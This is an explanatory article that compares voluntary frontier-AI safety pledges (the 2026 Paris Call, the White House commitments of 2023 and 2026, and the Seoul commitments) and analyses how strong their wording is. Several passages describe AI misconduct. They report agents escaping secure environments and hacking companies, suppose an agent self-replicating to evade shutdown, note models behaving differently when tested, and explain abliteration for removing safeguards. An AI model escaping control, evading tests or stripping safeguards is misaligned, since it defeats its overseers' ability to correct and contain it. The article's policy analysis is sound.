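# The Paris Call of November 2026 and earlier voluntary commitments on frontier AI

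## What is a voluntary commitment on frontier AI?

A voluntary commitment on frontier AI is a public promise by a company that builds the most capable AI models to take precautions that no law obliges it to take. Governments usually ask for such promises and publish them. A company that breaks one faces no legal penalty under the promise itself. The practice took its present form in July 2023, when the Biden administration collected pledges from leading AI companies at the White House. In the most recent case, on 9 November 2026, leaders of nine countries and the chief executives of nine companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency released the text that evening under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

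A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering medical questions and drafting letters, whereas a narrow model does a single job, such as playing chess. Models lose the "frontier" label as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024 but has long since stopped being one. A pledge about "frontier models" therefore covers a different set of models each year, even if its wording stays the same. There is also no agreed line between frontier models and the rest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes them only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

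### Laws, treaties and company policies

A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53, which requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents.

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies cannot ordinarily be parties, so a treaty's duties usually apply to a developer only after a state has written them into its own law. The Paris Call looks a little like a treaty because heads of government signed it, but chief executives also signed it. The Dutch government published the text online as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) and categorised it as a "diplomatic statement".

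The closest thing to a voluntary commitment is a company's own policy. Many developers now publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. In the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company does not release a model at its "high" risk level and stops developing one at "critical". Those rules are demanding, but Meta wrote them alone and can change them without anyone else's agreement. By contrast, a company makes a voluntary commitment to a government, often alongside its competitors, and cannot quietly edit the wording afterwards. Such a commitment can include a promise to publish a safety framework, as 16 developers made in Seoul in 2024.

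Some texts are only partly voluntary. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the code exists to help them comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Other texts contain no promises from companies. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by 22 political leaders and ministers, but no companies. It calls on companies to let independent evaluators test models before release.

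### Why governments ask and companies agree

Governments usually choose voluntary commitments over legislation for speed. A legislature can take years to pass a technical statute, while developers release new models every few months. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A pledge is attractive while the evidence is still coming in because it is quick to obtain and easy to replace.

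Often there is also no law to fall back on. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary. The US federal government has so far preferred this approach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord of September 2026 as a decision to stay with self-regulation. But the signatories wrote that it might in time make sense to turn their steps into laws and regulations, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A pledge can therefore become the basis for legislation or a substitute for it, and it is hard to tell which when the pledge is signed.

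A voluntary commitment can also cover a company's work in places outside a national regulator's reach. A government can set conditions for products sold on its own market, but it has little control over what a laboratory does abroad before a product exists. The signatories of the Paris Call give this as a reason for acting together, since frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact.

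Governments can also make informal, one-off requests about a particular model. In the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could assess its capabilities. According to *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI gave the model to "trusted partners" first and released it to the public on 9 July. Unlike such a request, a voluntary commitment is supposed to apply to later models too, without the government having to ask.

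Companies have their own reasons to sign. Customers buy more readily from an industry they trust, and the Paris signatories link independent evaluation to trust and wider adoption of AI. The signatories also want governments to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. A joint pledge can also ease competitive pressure. A developer that spends an extra two months on testing loses ground to one that does not, but it loses less if both have promised to test.

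A less flattering motive is to head off stricter rules. The timing of the September accord is weak evidence for this motive. The executives signed as calls mounted for tighter guardrails, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, but a company that sincerely wanted common rules would also sign when public attention was high, because that is when governments ask.

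### The vocabulary of the pledges

Loss of control is the most contested term in these texts. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary uses a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". For example, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries and keep running after its developer has switched off the original. The system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

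The second half of the definition matters when people apply the term to real events. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into companies. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI four months after the attack. An escape of this sort is a failure of control, but it is loss of control in the strict sense only if the developer cannot end it without unacceptable losses.

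Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intend. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but differed from the one the researchers intended.

Misuse, which many authors call malicious use, is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as running a fraud or seeking help with a biological weapon. When an agent breaks into a company's network, it is misuse if a criminal told the agent to do it, and misalignment if the agent did it unprompted to complete some other task. The two need different remedies, since vetting customers helps against the criminal but does nothing about an agent that acts unprompted.

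A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions to grow a dangerous pathogen. Recent pledges often mention shutdown mechanisms, which are the technical and organisational means by which a developer can restrict, pause or stop a model. One example is a procedure for shutting down every running copy at once.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team might take a question the model refuses to answer, rewrite it as a scene in a novel, and see whether the model then answers. Finding no flaws is weaker evidence than it looks, because red teams often miss them, particularly when they have little access to the model or few resources.

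Independent evaluation is the testing of a model, or a review of its safeguards, by a body that the developer does not control. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks that a model would have to master to copy itself to new machines. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks. An audit is a related exercise in which the auditor checks whether a company or system conforms to a standard or policy. It can find that a company followed its own rules without showing that the model is safe.

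A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Companies commonly write thresholds as if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon, the company tightens security and monitors use in real time. It is difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had done so, and they added the safeguards as a precaution.

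An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. The French company Mistral AI has released Mistral Small 3.1 this way. Outsiders can study and adapt such a model on their own machines, but they can also remove its safeguards. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, a promise to shut a model down means much less once its weights are public.

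### Five questions for reading a pledge

Pledges tend to sound alike, but five questions help to tell them apart: who is promising, what they promise to do, when they will do it, who checks, and what happens if they break the promise. In an invented example, a weak pledge might read "Signatories will consider testing their frontier models," and a stronger one "Company A will not release a frontier model before it has passed test X."

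The first sentence has a group as its subject. If a text binds "signatories", or governments, researchers and developers jointly, each can assume that the duty falls on someone else. The second sentence names one company. The verbs differ even more. A company can keep a promise to "consider" testing just by holding a meeting on the subject, and no outsider could show that it had broken the promise. Whether a model passed test X before its release is a matter of fact. The first sentence also sets no date, while the second ties the test to the model's release, so a reader knows when the company must have met its commitment.

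A promise to test a model before release still lets a company use the untested model internally for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so a promise that applied from the start of training or internal use would cover them.

Even the stronger sentence leaves the last two questions unanswered. Company A could run and grade test X itself, then announce a pass. The sentence would need to name an examiner, as in "a test that the national AI institute runs and whose result it publishes", and a consequence, for example that Company A withdraws any model it has released without a pass. Real pledges are usually weakest on these two points. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out that the accord is not legally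 enforceable.

A precisely worded promise is not necessarily useful, because the test it names may be a poor one or become one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. A pass can therefore be weaker evidence than it once was. Precise wording can also reduce the number of signatories. Nine companies might accept a loose commitment when only two would accept a strict version. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from the least careful developer could reasonably prefer the loose version, provided that it changes what that developer does. The best available evidence on whether it would is companies' record of keeping earlier promises.

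### The texts compared

- July 2023: the White House commitments, which AI companies made to the Biden administration.
- May 2024: the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers made at the AI Seoul Summit.
- February 2025: the 2025 Paris declaration, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the AI Action Summit.
- 21 September 2026: the Call for Control, an appeal by national leaders that Norway and Finland launched.
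- 29 September 2026: the White House accord of 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump signed with the leaders of six technology companies.
- 9 November 2026: the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed.

Several texts have similar names. "Paris Call" is also the usual short name of a 2018 declaration on trust and security in cyberspace. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after the AI text, the French presidency (Élysée) published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), which concerns European industry. The Dutch title for the November text, "Paris Declaration", is easy to mistake for that of the summit declaration of February 2025.

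## What does the Paris Call commit its signatories to?

The Paris Call contains about fifteen promises, which vary widely in strength. For example, developers of frontier models commit outright to disclosing what their models can do, but they only acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Governments make fewer promises of their own than companies do, and none of the promises has a deadline.

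### The meeting of 9 November

President Macron held the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the first day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced it as a gathering of AI practitioners, researchers and industry figures, part of an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers. Heads of government also took part, some by video.

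Macron wrote on X that about 50 people took part, in Paris and online. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The UN and the OECD sent delegates. According to Business AM's *La France souhaite mieux maîtriser les risques liés à l'IA* (2026), eight countries besides France took part: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in a call that Macron chaired, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). With so many participants, officials had presumably settled most of the text beforehand.

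Macron wrote afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists them in English as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The French presidency also advertised "concrete actions" in its *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The three priorities match the three parts of the Call, but the Call is more cautious than Macron's summary.

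### The promises and their verbs

The preamble creates no duties. In it the signatories describe AI as a driver of progress and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They credit several earlier efforts:

- the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree principles for developers of advanced AI
- the Seoul commitments
- a G7 meeting on AI at Evian in June 2026
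- a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September
- the Call for Control

The Paris Call does not mention either set of promises made at the White House or the 2025 Paris declaration, which came out of Macron's own summit.

The preamble also records agreement on "the need for a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Nine companies signed this statement, which was probably easy for them to accept because a framework can be clear and predictable without being strict.

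The promises follow. The table lists them in order, with the verbs from the English text on Government.nl.

| Promise | Who makes it | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers, developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Technical cooperation | All | "are committed to reinforcing" |
| Publication of non-sensitive evaluation findings | All | "agree to publish" |
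| Compliance with safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" |
| Legal clarity about liability | Policy makers | "recognize the need" |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to … support", where appropriate |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
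| Internal risk management, monitoring and red-teaming | Developers | "recognize the importance" |
| Governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | "are committed to working on" |
| Information sharing, reporting and early warning | Policy makers, researchers, developers | "are committed to" |
| Stronger incident reporting | All | "recognize the value" |
| New cooperation mechanism | All | "recognize the value … of exploring whether" |
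| Whistleblower channels | Policy makers | "commit to offer" |

In five of the fifteen rows, the signatories only acknowledge or recognise something. An acknowledgement is much harder to break than a promise to disclose or implement something. The five rows include liability, open-weight models and incident reporting, on which governments and companies have the most to lose from precise wording.

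### A common framework for evaluation and risk management

The framework does not exist yet. Policy makers, researchers and developers promise to build it from existing frameworks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models. It is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control.

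Shared methods would let governments compare test results from different companies. Suppose two companies each test whether a model can break into a computer network, but one allows a hundred attempts and a full set of hacking tools while the other allows ten attempts and no tools. A government could learn almost nothing from their scores about which model is more dangerous. The signatories recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that study AI, can help to make results comparable and open them to countries in different regions. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer of its own to question, so access to other people's results is probably the most useful thing in the text for it.

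The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The repository is one of the easier promises to check, since anyone can see whether it exists and who has contributed what.

The signatories do not define "non-sensitive". Some exception for sensitive material is necessary, because a protocol that got a model to explain how to make a virus more transmissible would also be useful to an attacker. But whoever ran the evaluation apparently decides what is sensitive, so a company could use the exception to withhold a result that was only embarrassing.

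### Responsibility and accountability

The second part opens with the principle that everyone in the AI industry is responsible according to their role. All signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. Those authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with independent third-party evaluation.

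This is the strictest language in the text, but what it requires depends on the country. Companies must already comply by law where an authority has set binding standards, and the promise requires nothing where no authority has set or recognised any. It adds most where an authority recognises an industry standard without waiting for a legislature to act, because the signatories have then promised to follow that standard. The wording fits the European Union badly, because the European Commission, not a national authority, supervises general-purpose models there under the AI Act.

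**Liability.** Policy makers recognise the need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible and accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. For example, a criminal might use a Canadian company's model, running on servers in Norway, to shut down hospitals in Japan. The hospitals might sue the criminal, the owner of the servers or the developer, and courts in the three countries could disagree about who is liable. The signatories accept that governments should settle such questions in advance, but no government promises to pass a law, and the text does not specify whether developers should pay.

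The sentence on liability also aims both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, and these aims can conflict. For example, a cap on damages would give companies a great deal of certainty but leave the victims of a very large accident partly uncompensated.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This is one of the firmest promises because it has no qualifier, but it doesn't specify who must receive the information or when. A company could brief one government in private, or publish the information a month after release, and still keep the promise. Because the promise covers only known risks, a developer that tests very little will have little to disclose. In the same passage, developers commit to support independent evaluation where appropriate and to implement means of shutting down models within their control.

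**Open-weight models.** Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove or circumvent safeguards, and the text names one technique, "abliteration". To use it, someone with a model's weights runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers. By comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases, they can find a pattern associated with refusal. They then edit the weights to suppress that pattern. The edited model seldom refuses anything and otherwise works much as before. The process takes far less computing power than training a model.

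The developers also acknowledge the importance of addressing the risk while preserving the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety. But they don't commit to any specific step, such as testing how dangerous a model is without its safeguards before publishing its weights, or withholding the weights of any model above a given risk threshold. The mix of signatories may explain this caution. Mistral AI releases open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them, whereas Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. A rule against releasing dangerous weights could therefore be a heavy burden for Mistral AI and Hugging Face but not for Anthropic.

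**Internal governance.** Developers recognise the importance of internal rules that require continuous risk management, rigorous red-teaming, and real-time monitoring for emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear in a model without anyone having aimed for them. The rules should also provide transparent reporting lines that protect the company's researchers. The drafting is odd because developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" these measures, which makes the strong verb "mandate" depend on the weaker "recognize".

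Signatories are also "committed to working on" a governance structure that assigns duties clearly, has enough resources and includes independent oversight. A company could keep this commitment by working on such a structure for years without finishing it. It is unclear whether the overseers must come from outside the company or could be a committee of its own board.

### Incidents, early warning and whistleblowers

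The third part opens with a firm commitment by policy makers, researchers and developers to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alerts essential for preventing "cascading systemic risks", meaning failures that spread from one system to the next. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, summarises this as a commitment by the companies to provide early warnings. That is a fair summary of the opening sentence, but the details that follow are much weaker.

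The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting incidents. They want to classify incidents in the same way and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signals of serious harm. This information could be shared among companies, among governments, or between the two. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

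Both aims are sensible. If one company records an agent's escape from a test environment as a security breach and another records a similar escape as a software bug, nobody can count escapes across the industry. Early signals matter because near misses are informative. An agent that tries and fails to copy itself to an outside server has hurt no one, but developers with similar agents would want to hear about it.

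Still, the Paris Call does not clearly require companies to do anything differently. Under it, OpenAI has not promised to notify a government, or to warn Hugging Face within a day or even a week, if its agents attack the platform again. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring incident reports.

Governments make their firmest promise on whistleblowers. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels to employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks, so that these people can speak up without fear of being sued or losing their jobs. Outsiders can check whether each of the nine governments has opened such a channel.

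However, the promise does not extend to the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters, because the US government did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco who thinks a model is dangerous must rely on American law, including the whistleblower protections in SB 53, while a colleague in London could use a British channel once one exists. The companies do not promise to refrain from retaliation or to release staff from confidentiality agreements. The closest they come is the clause on internal reporting lines, in which they only recognise the importance of protecting researchers.

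### Two lists of signatories

Canada published the first list of signatories on the evening of the meeting, in its Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government published a different list the next morning.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
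| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The three extra governments are easy to explain, because all three had taken part in the meeting and Canada had warned that it was still updating the statement. The absence of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, from one list is harder to explain. The company may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may contain a mistake, and neither government gives a reason. The list that omits Sakana AI includes Japan's government, but neither document connects the two facts.

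The four civil society signatories on the Canadian list were Yoshua Bengio for LawZero, a research organisation that works on safe AI; Henry Papadatos for SaferAI; Nicolas Miailhe for AI Safety Connect; and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde for Ifri, a French institute of international relations. The Dutch list contains only leaders and chief executives, and no researchers. The text commits "researchers" to the common framework and to information sharing, so it is somewhat unclear who is making those promises.

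Two of the companies are not obvious developers of frontier models: Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with artificial presenters. The guest list of the G7 meeting in June may explain their inclusion. London Mercury's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with one company for each G7 country except the United States: Cohere for Canada, Mistral AI for France, Black Forest Labs for Germany, Domyn for Italy, Sakana AI for Japan and Synthesia for the United Kingdom. All of them except Google DeepMind were on the first Paris list, together with Microsoft and Hugging Face. The signatories therefore include several national champions as well as builders of the most capable models. The promises on disclosure, shutdown and safeguards apply to "developers of frontier models", which the text does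 not define, so they may bind fewer than nine companies.

The copies also differ slightly in wording. In the Canadian copy, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the English text from the Élysée add "and verification". The word occurs only in the preamble, and no promise refers to it. The addition could have been important if one did, because in arms control verification means checking that the other parties are keeping their side of an agreement. The Canadian page is timestamped 13:40, which would be 19:40 in Paris, and the Élysée's 20:35, so Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft.

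The French version, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), opens the same way as the English. Its title uses only *sécurité* where the English has "safety and security", since the French word can cover protection from both accidents and attackers. The first sentence uses separate words for the two ideas, *sûre* and *sécurisée*.

### Who did not sign

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott and Stanciuc both noted these absences, but neither reported a reason from any of the four. The American absence is the most conspicuous because Bessent took part in the discussions, and his was the only participating national government not on the Dutch list.

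Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers are also on neither list. Germany and Italy each have a company among the signatories, but their governments did not sign. South Korea, whose capital the Seoul commitments are named after, and India, which hosted the global AI summit of February 2026, are also absent. Business AM observed that the official list of participants included nobody from the European Union, despite the EU's central role in setting rules for AI. Three of its member states, Finland, France and the Netherlands, signed for themselves.

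Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed even though the US government did not, so its absence does not explain why Google and Meta did not sign. Google had also been in contact with the French hosts, since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the executives at the G7 meeting in June.

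## What did companies promise at the White House and in Seoul?

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. The White House commitments are a list of eight practices, such as testing models and marking AI-generated images. In Seoul, each company promised to write and publish its own rules for severe risks, including the point at which it would withhold a model.

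### Eight promises at the White House

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibilities. On 21 July those four returned with Amazon, Inflection and Meta to announce the commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists 20 governments the administration had consulted. Five of them later signed the Paris Call: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

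Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

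The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight promises and groups them under safety, security and trust. The Paris Call repeats three of them, two only in part.

| Group | White House promise | In the Paris Call? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Internal and external red-teaming | Partly: developers recognise the importance of internal red-teaming and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
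| Safety | Information sharing among companies and governments | Yes |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | No |
| Security | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | No |
| Trust | Marking of AI-generated audio and images | No |
| Trust | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Partly: developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but not necessarily to the public |
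| Trust | Research on societal risks, such as bias | No |
| Trust | Use of AI on society's greatest challenges | No |

The White House commitments are stricter than the Seoul ones on public reports. Companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the results of adversarial testing and the model's effects on fairness. An outsider can check whether such a report exists. The red-teaming promise is also fairly specific and lists dangers to test for, from weapons and cyberattacks to bias and self-replication, but it applies only to public releases.

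In July 2023 the promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the "current" industry frontier. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted everything the companies were already selling, as well as any new model that only equalled GPT-4. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023, in which case the promises now cover nearly every large model, or moves with the industry, in which case they cover only a model more powerful than all its competitors.

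That test would have required little of a company like Salesforce, which might never build the world's strongest model. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore covered any model more powerful than the best one the signatory had already built. The new version also added some qualifiers, such as that companies would look for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

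The companies intended to keep their 2023 promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover some of the same ground, so a company could argue that some of its promises have lapsed, and that would be hard to disprove.

### Promises that the Paris Call does not repeat

The most surprising omission is the protection of model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. In 2023 the companies promised to limit access to staff who need it, to set up a programme to detect insider threats, and to store and use the weights in a secure environment. The promise applies only to unreleased weights, so it did not stop Meta from releasing Llama 3 openly the following year.

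The signatories also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in their systems and report them responsibly. The Paris Call's whistleblower channels are for people who fear retaliation, and offer nothing to an independent researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards and wants the developer to fix it.

The full text of the promise to mark AI-generated content covers only audio and visual material, so it excludes AI-written news articles. The administration's fact sheet described the promise more broadly, as mechanisms to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated". Companies could use a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the image or sound, or provenance data, which record where a file came from. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies also promised tools for checking whether an item came from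 their systems, but a newspaper with a suspicious photograph might have to try one company's tool after another.

Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, which make images and videos, signed the Paris Call but neither of the earlier texts. They may mark their output by choice or because a law requires it, but they have not promised to in any of the three.

The Paris Call also contains no promises on bias, privacy or the protection of children, or on using AI against climate change and cancer, probably because it focuses more narrowly on severe risks. The public loses little from these gaps, since nobody could show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research. The focus on severe risks does not explain the lack of a promise to protect model weights, because theft could put a dangerous model in the hands of criminals or a hostile state.

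### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The 16 original signatories included all seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM, which joined that September. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted the signatories' geographical spread. Zhipu AI is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates.

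Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20 companies, including three from China. No Chinese or Gulf company signed the White House commitments or the Paris Call, although the government of Bahrain signed the Call.

The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House practices, often in the same words, as "current best practices". Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu AI, which had not signed in Washington, therefore accepted the list too. The main part of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets three outcomes for the companies to achieve:

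- **Risk management.** They identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, using thresholds that they set in advance.
- **Accountability.** They keep to those rules, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources to do so.
- **Transparency.** They show the public and governments how they are doing this.

To demonstrate all this, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could therefore check at that point whether each company's framework existed. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one.

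The Seoul text also covers a slightly different set of models. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so it includes a model that only equals the most advanced. Companies promised to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

### How a safety framework works

The idea is older than the Seoul summit. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. In Seoul, governments persuaded other companies to promise the same. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a good example of the method.

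To assess the risk, the company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster. Each such pathway is called a threat model, and the most common ones in published frameworks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The company then tests whether its model has the necessary abilities. A simple test can miss them, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to, and a determined user may get around the refusal. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared therefore include plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

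**Set thresholds.** OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any single improvement reaching the threshold. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.

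The company decides in advance which safeguards each threshold requires. Most frameworks combine security for the model's weights with limits on what users can do, such as filters or restricted access. More dangerous models must have security that can withstand more capable thieves.

**Act when a model reaches a threshold.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. The Seoul signatories also agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

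**Report publicly.** Companies publish how they carry out these steps, but they can withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate damage. They should still share what they withhold with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on risk reports that covers their timing, redactions and external review. The Seoul text only requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company could comply by saying that they don't.

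### A common list or each company's own rules

The Seoul commitments improve on the 2023 White House list mainly by linking test results to decisions. Suppose a company discovers that its new model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Under the White House commitments, the company should have tested for this danger and should publish its evaluations as far as it responsibly can, but it can then release the model anyway. Under the Seoul commitments, it must compare the result with its own threshold and hold the model back if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

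The weakness of the Seoul design is that each company sets its own threshold. The signatories said thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including governments as appropriate, but no one has to approve them. A company with a very high threshold can release almost anything and still keep its commitment. At the White House, companies that signed the same version of the list at least made the same promises.

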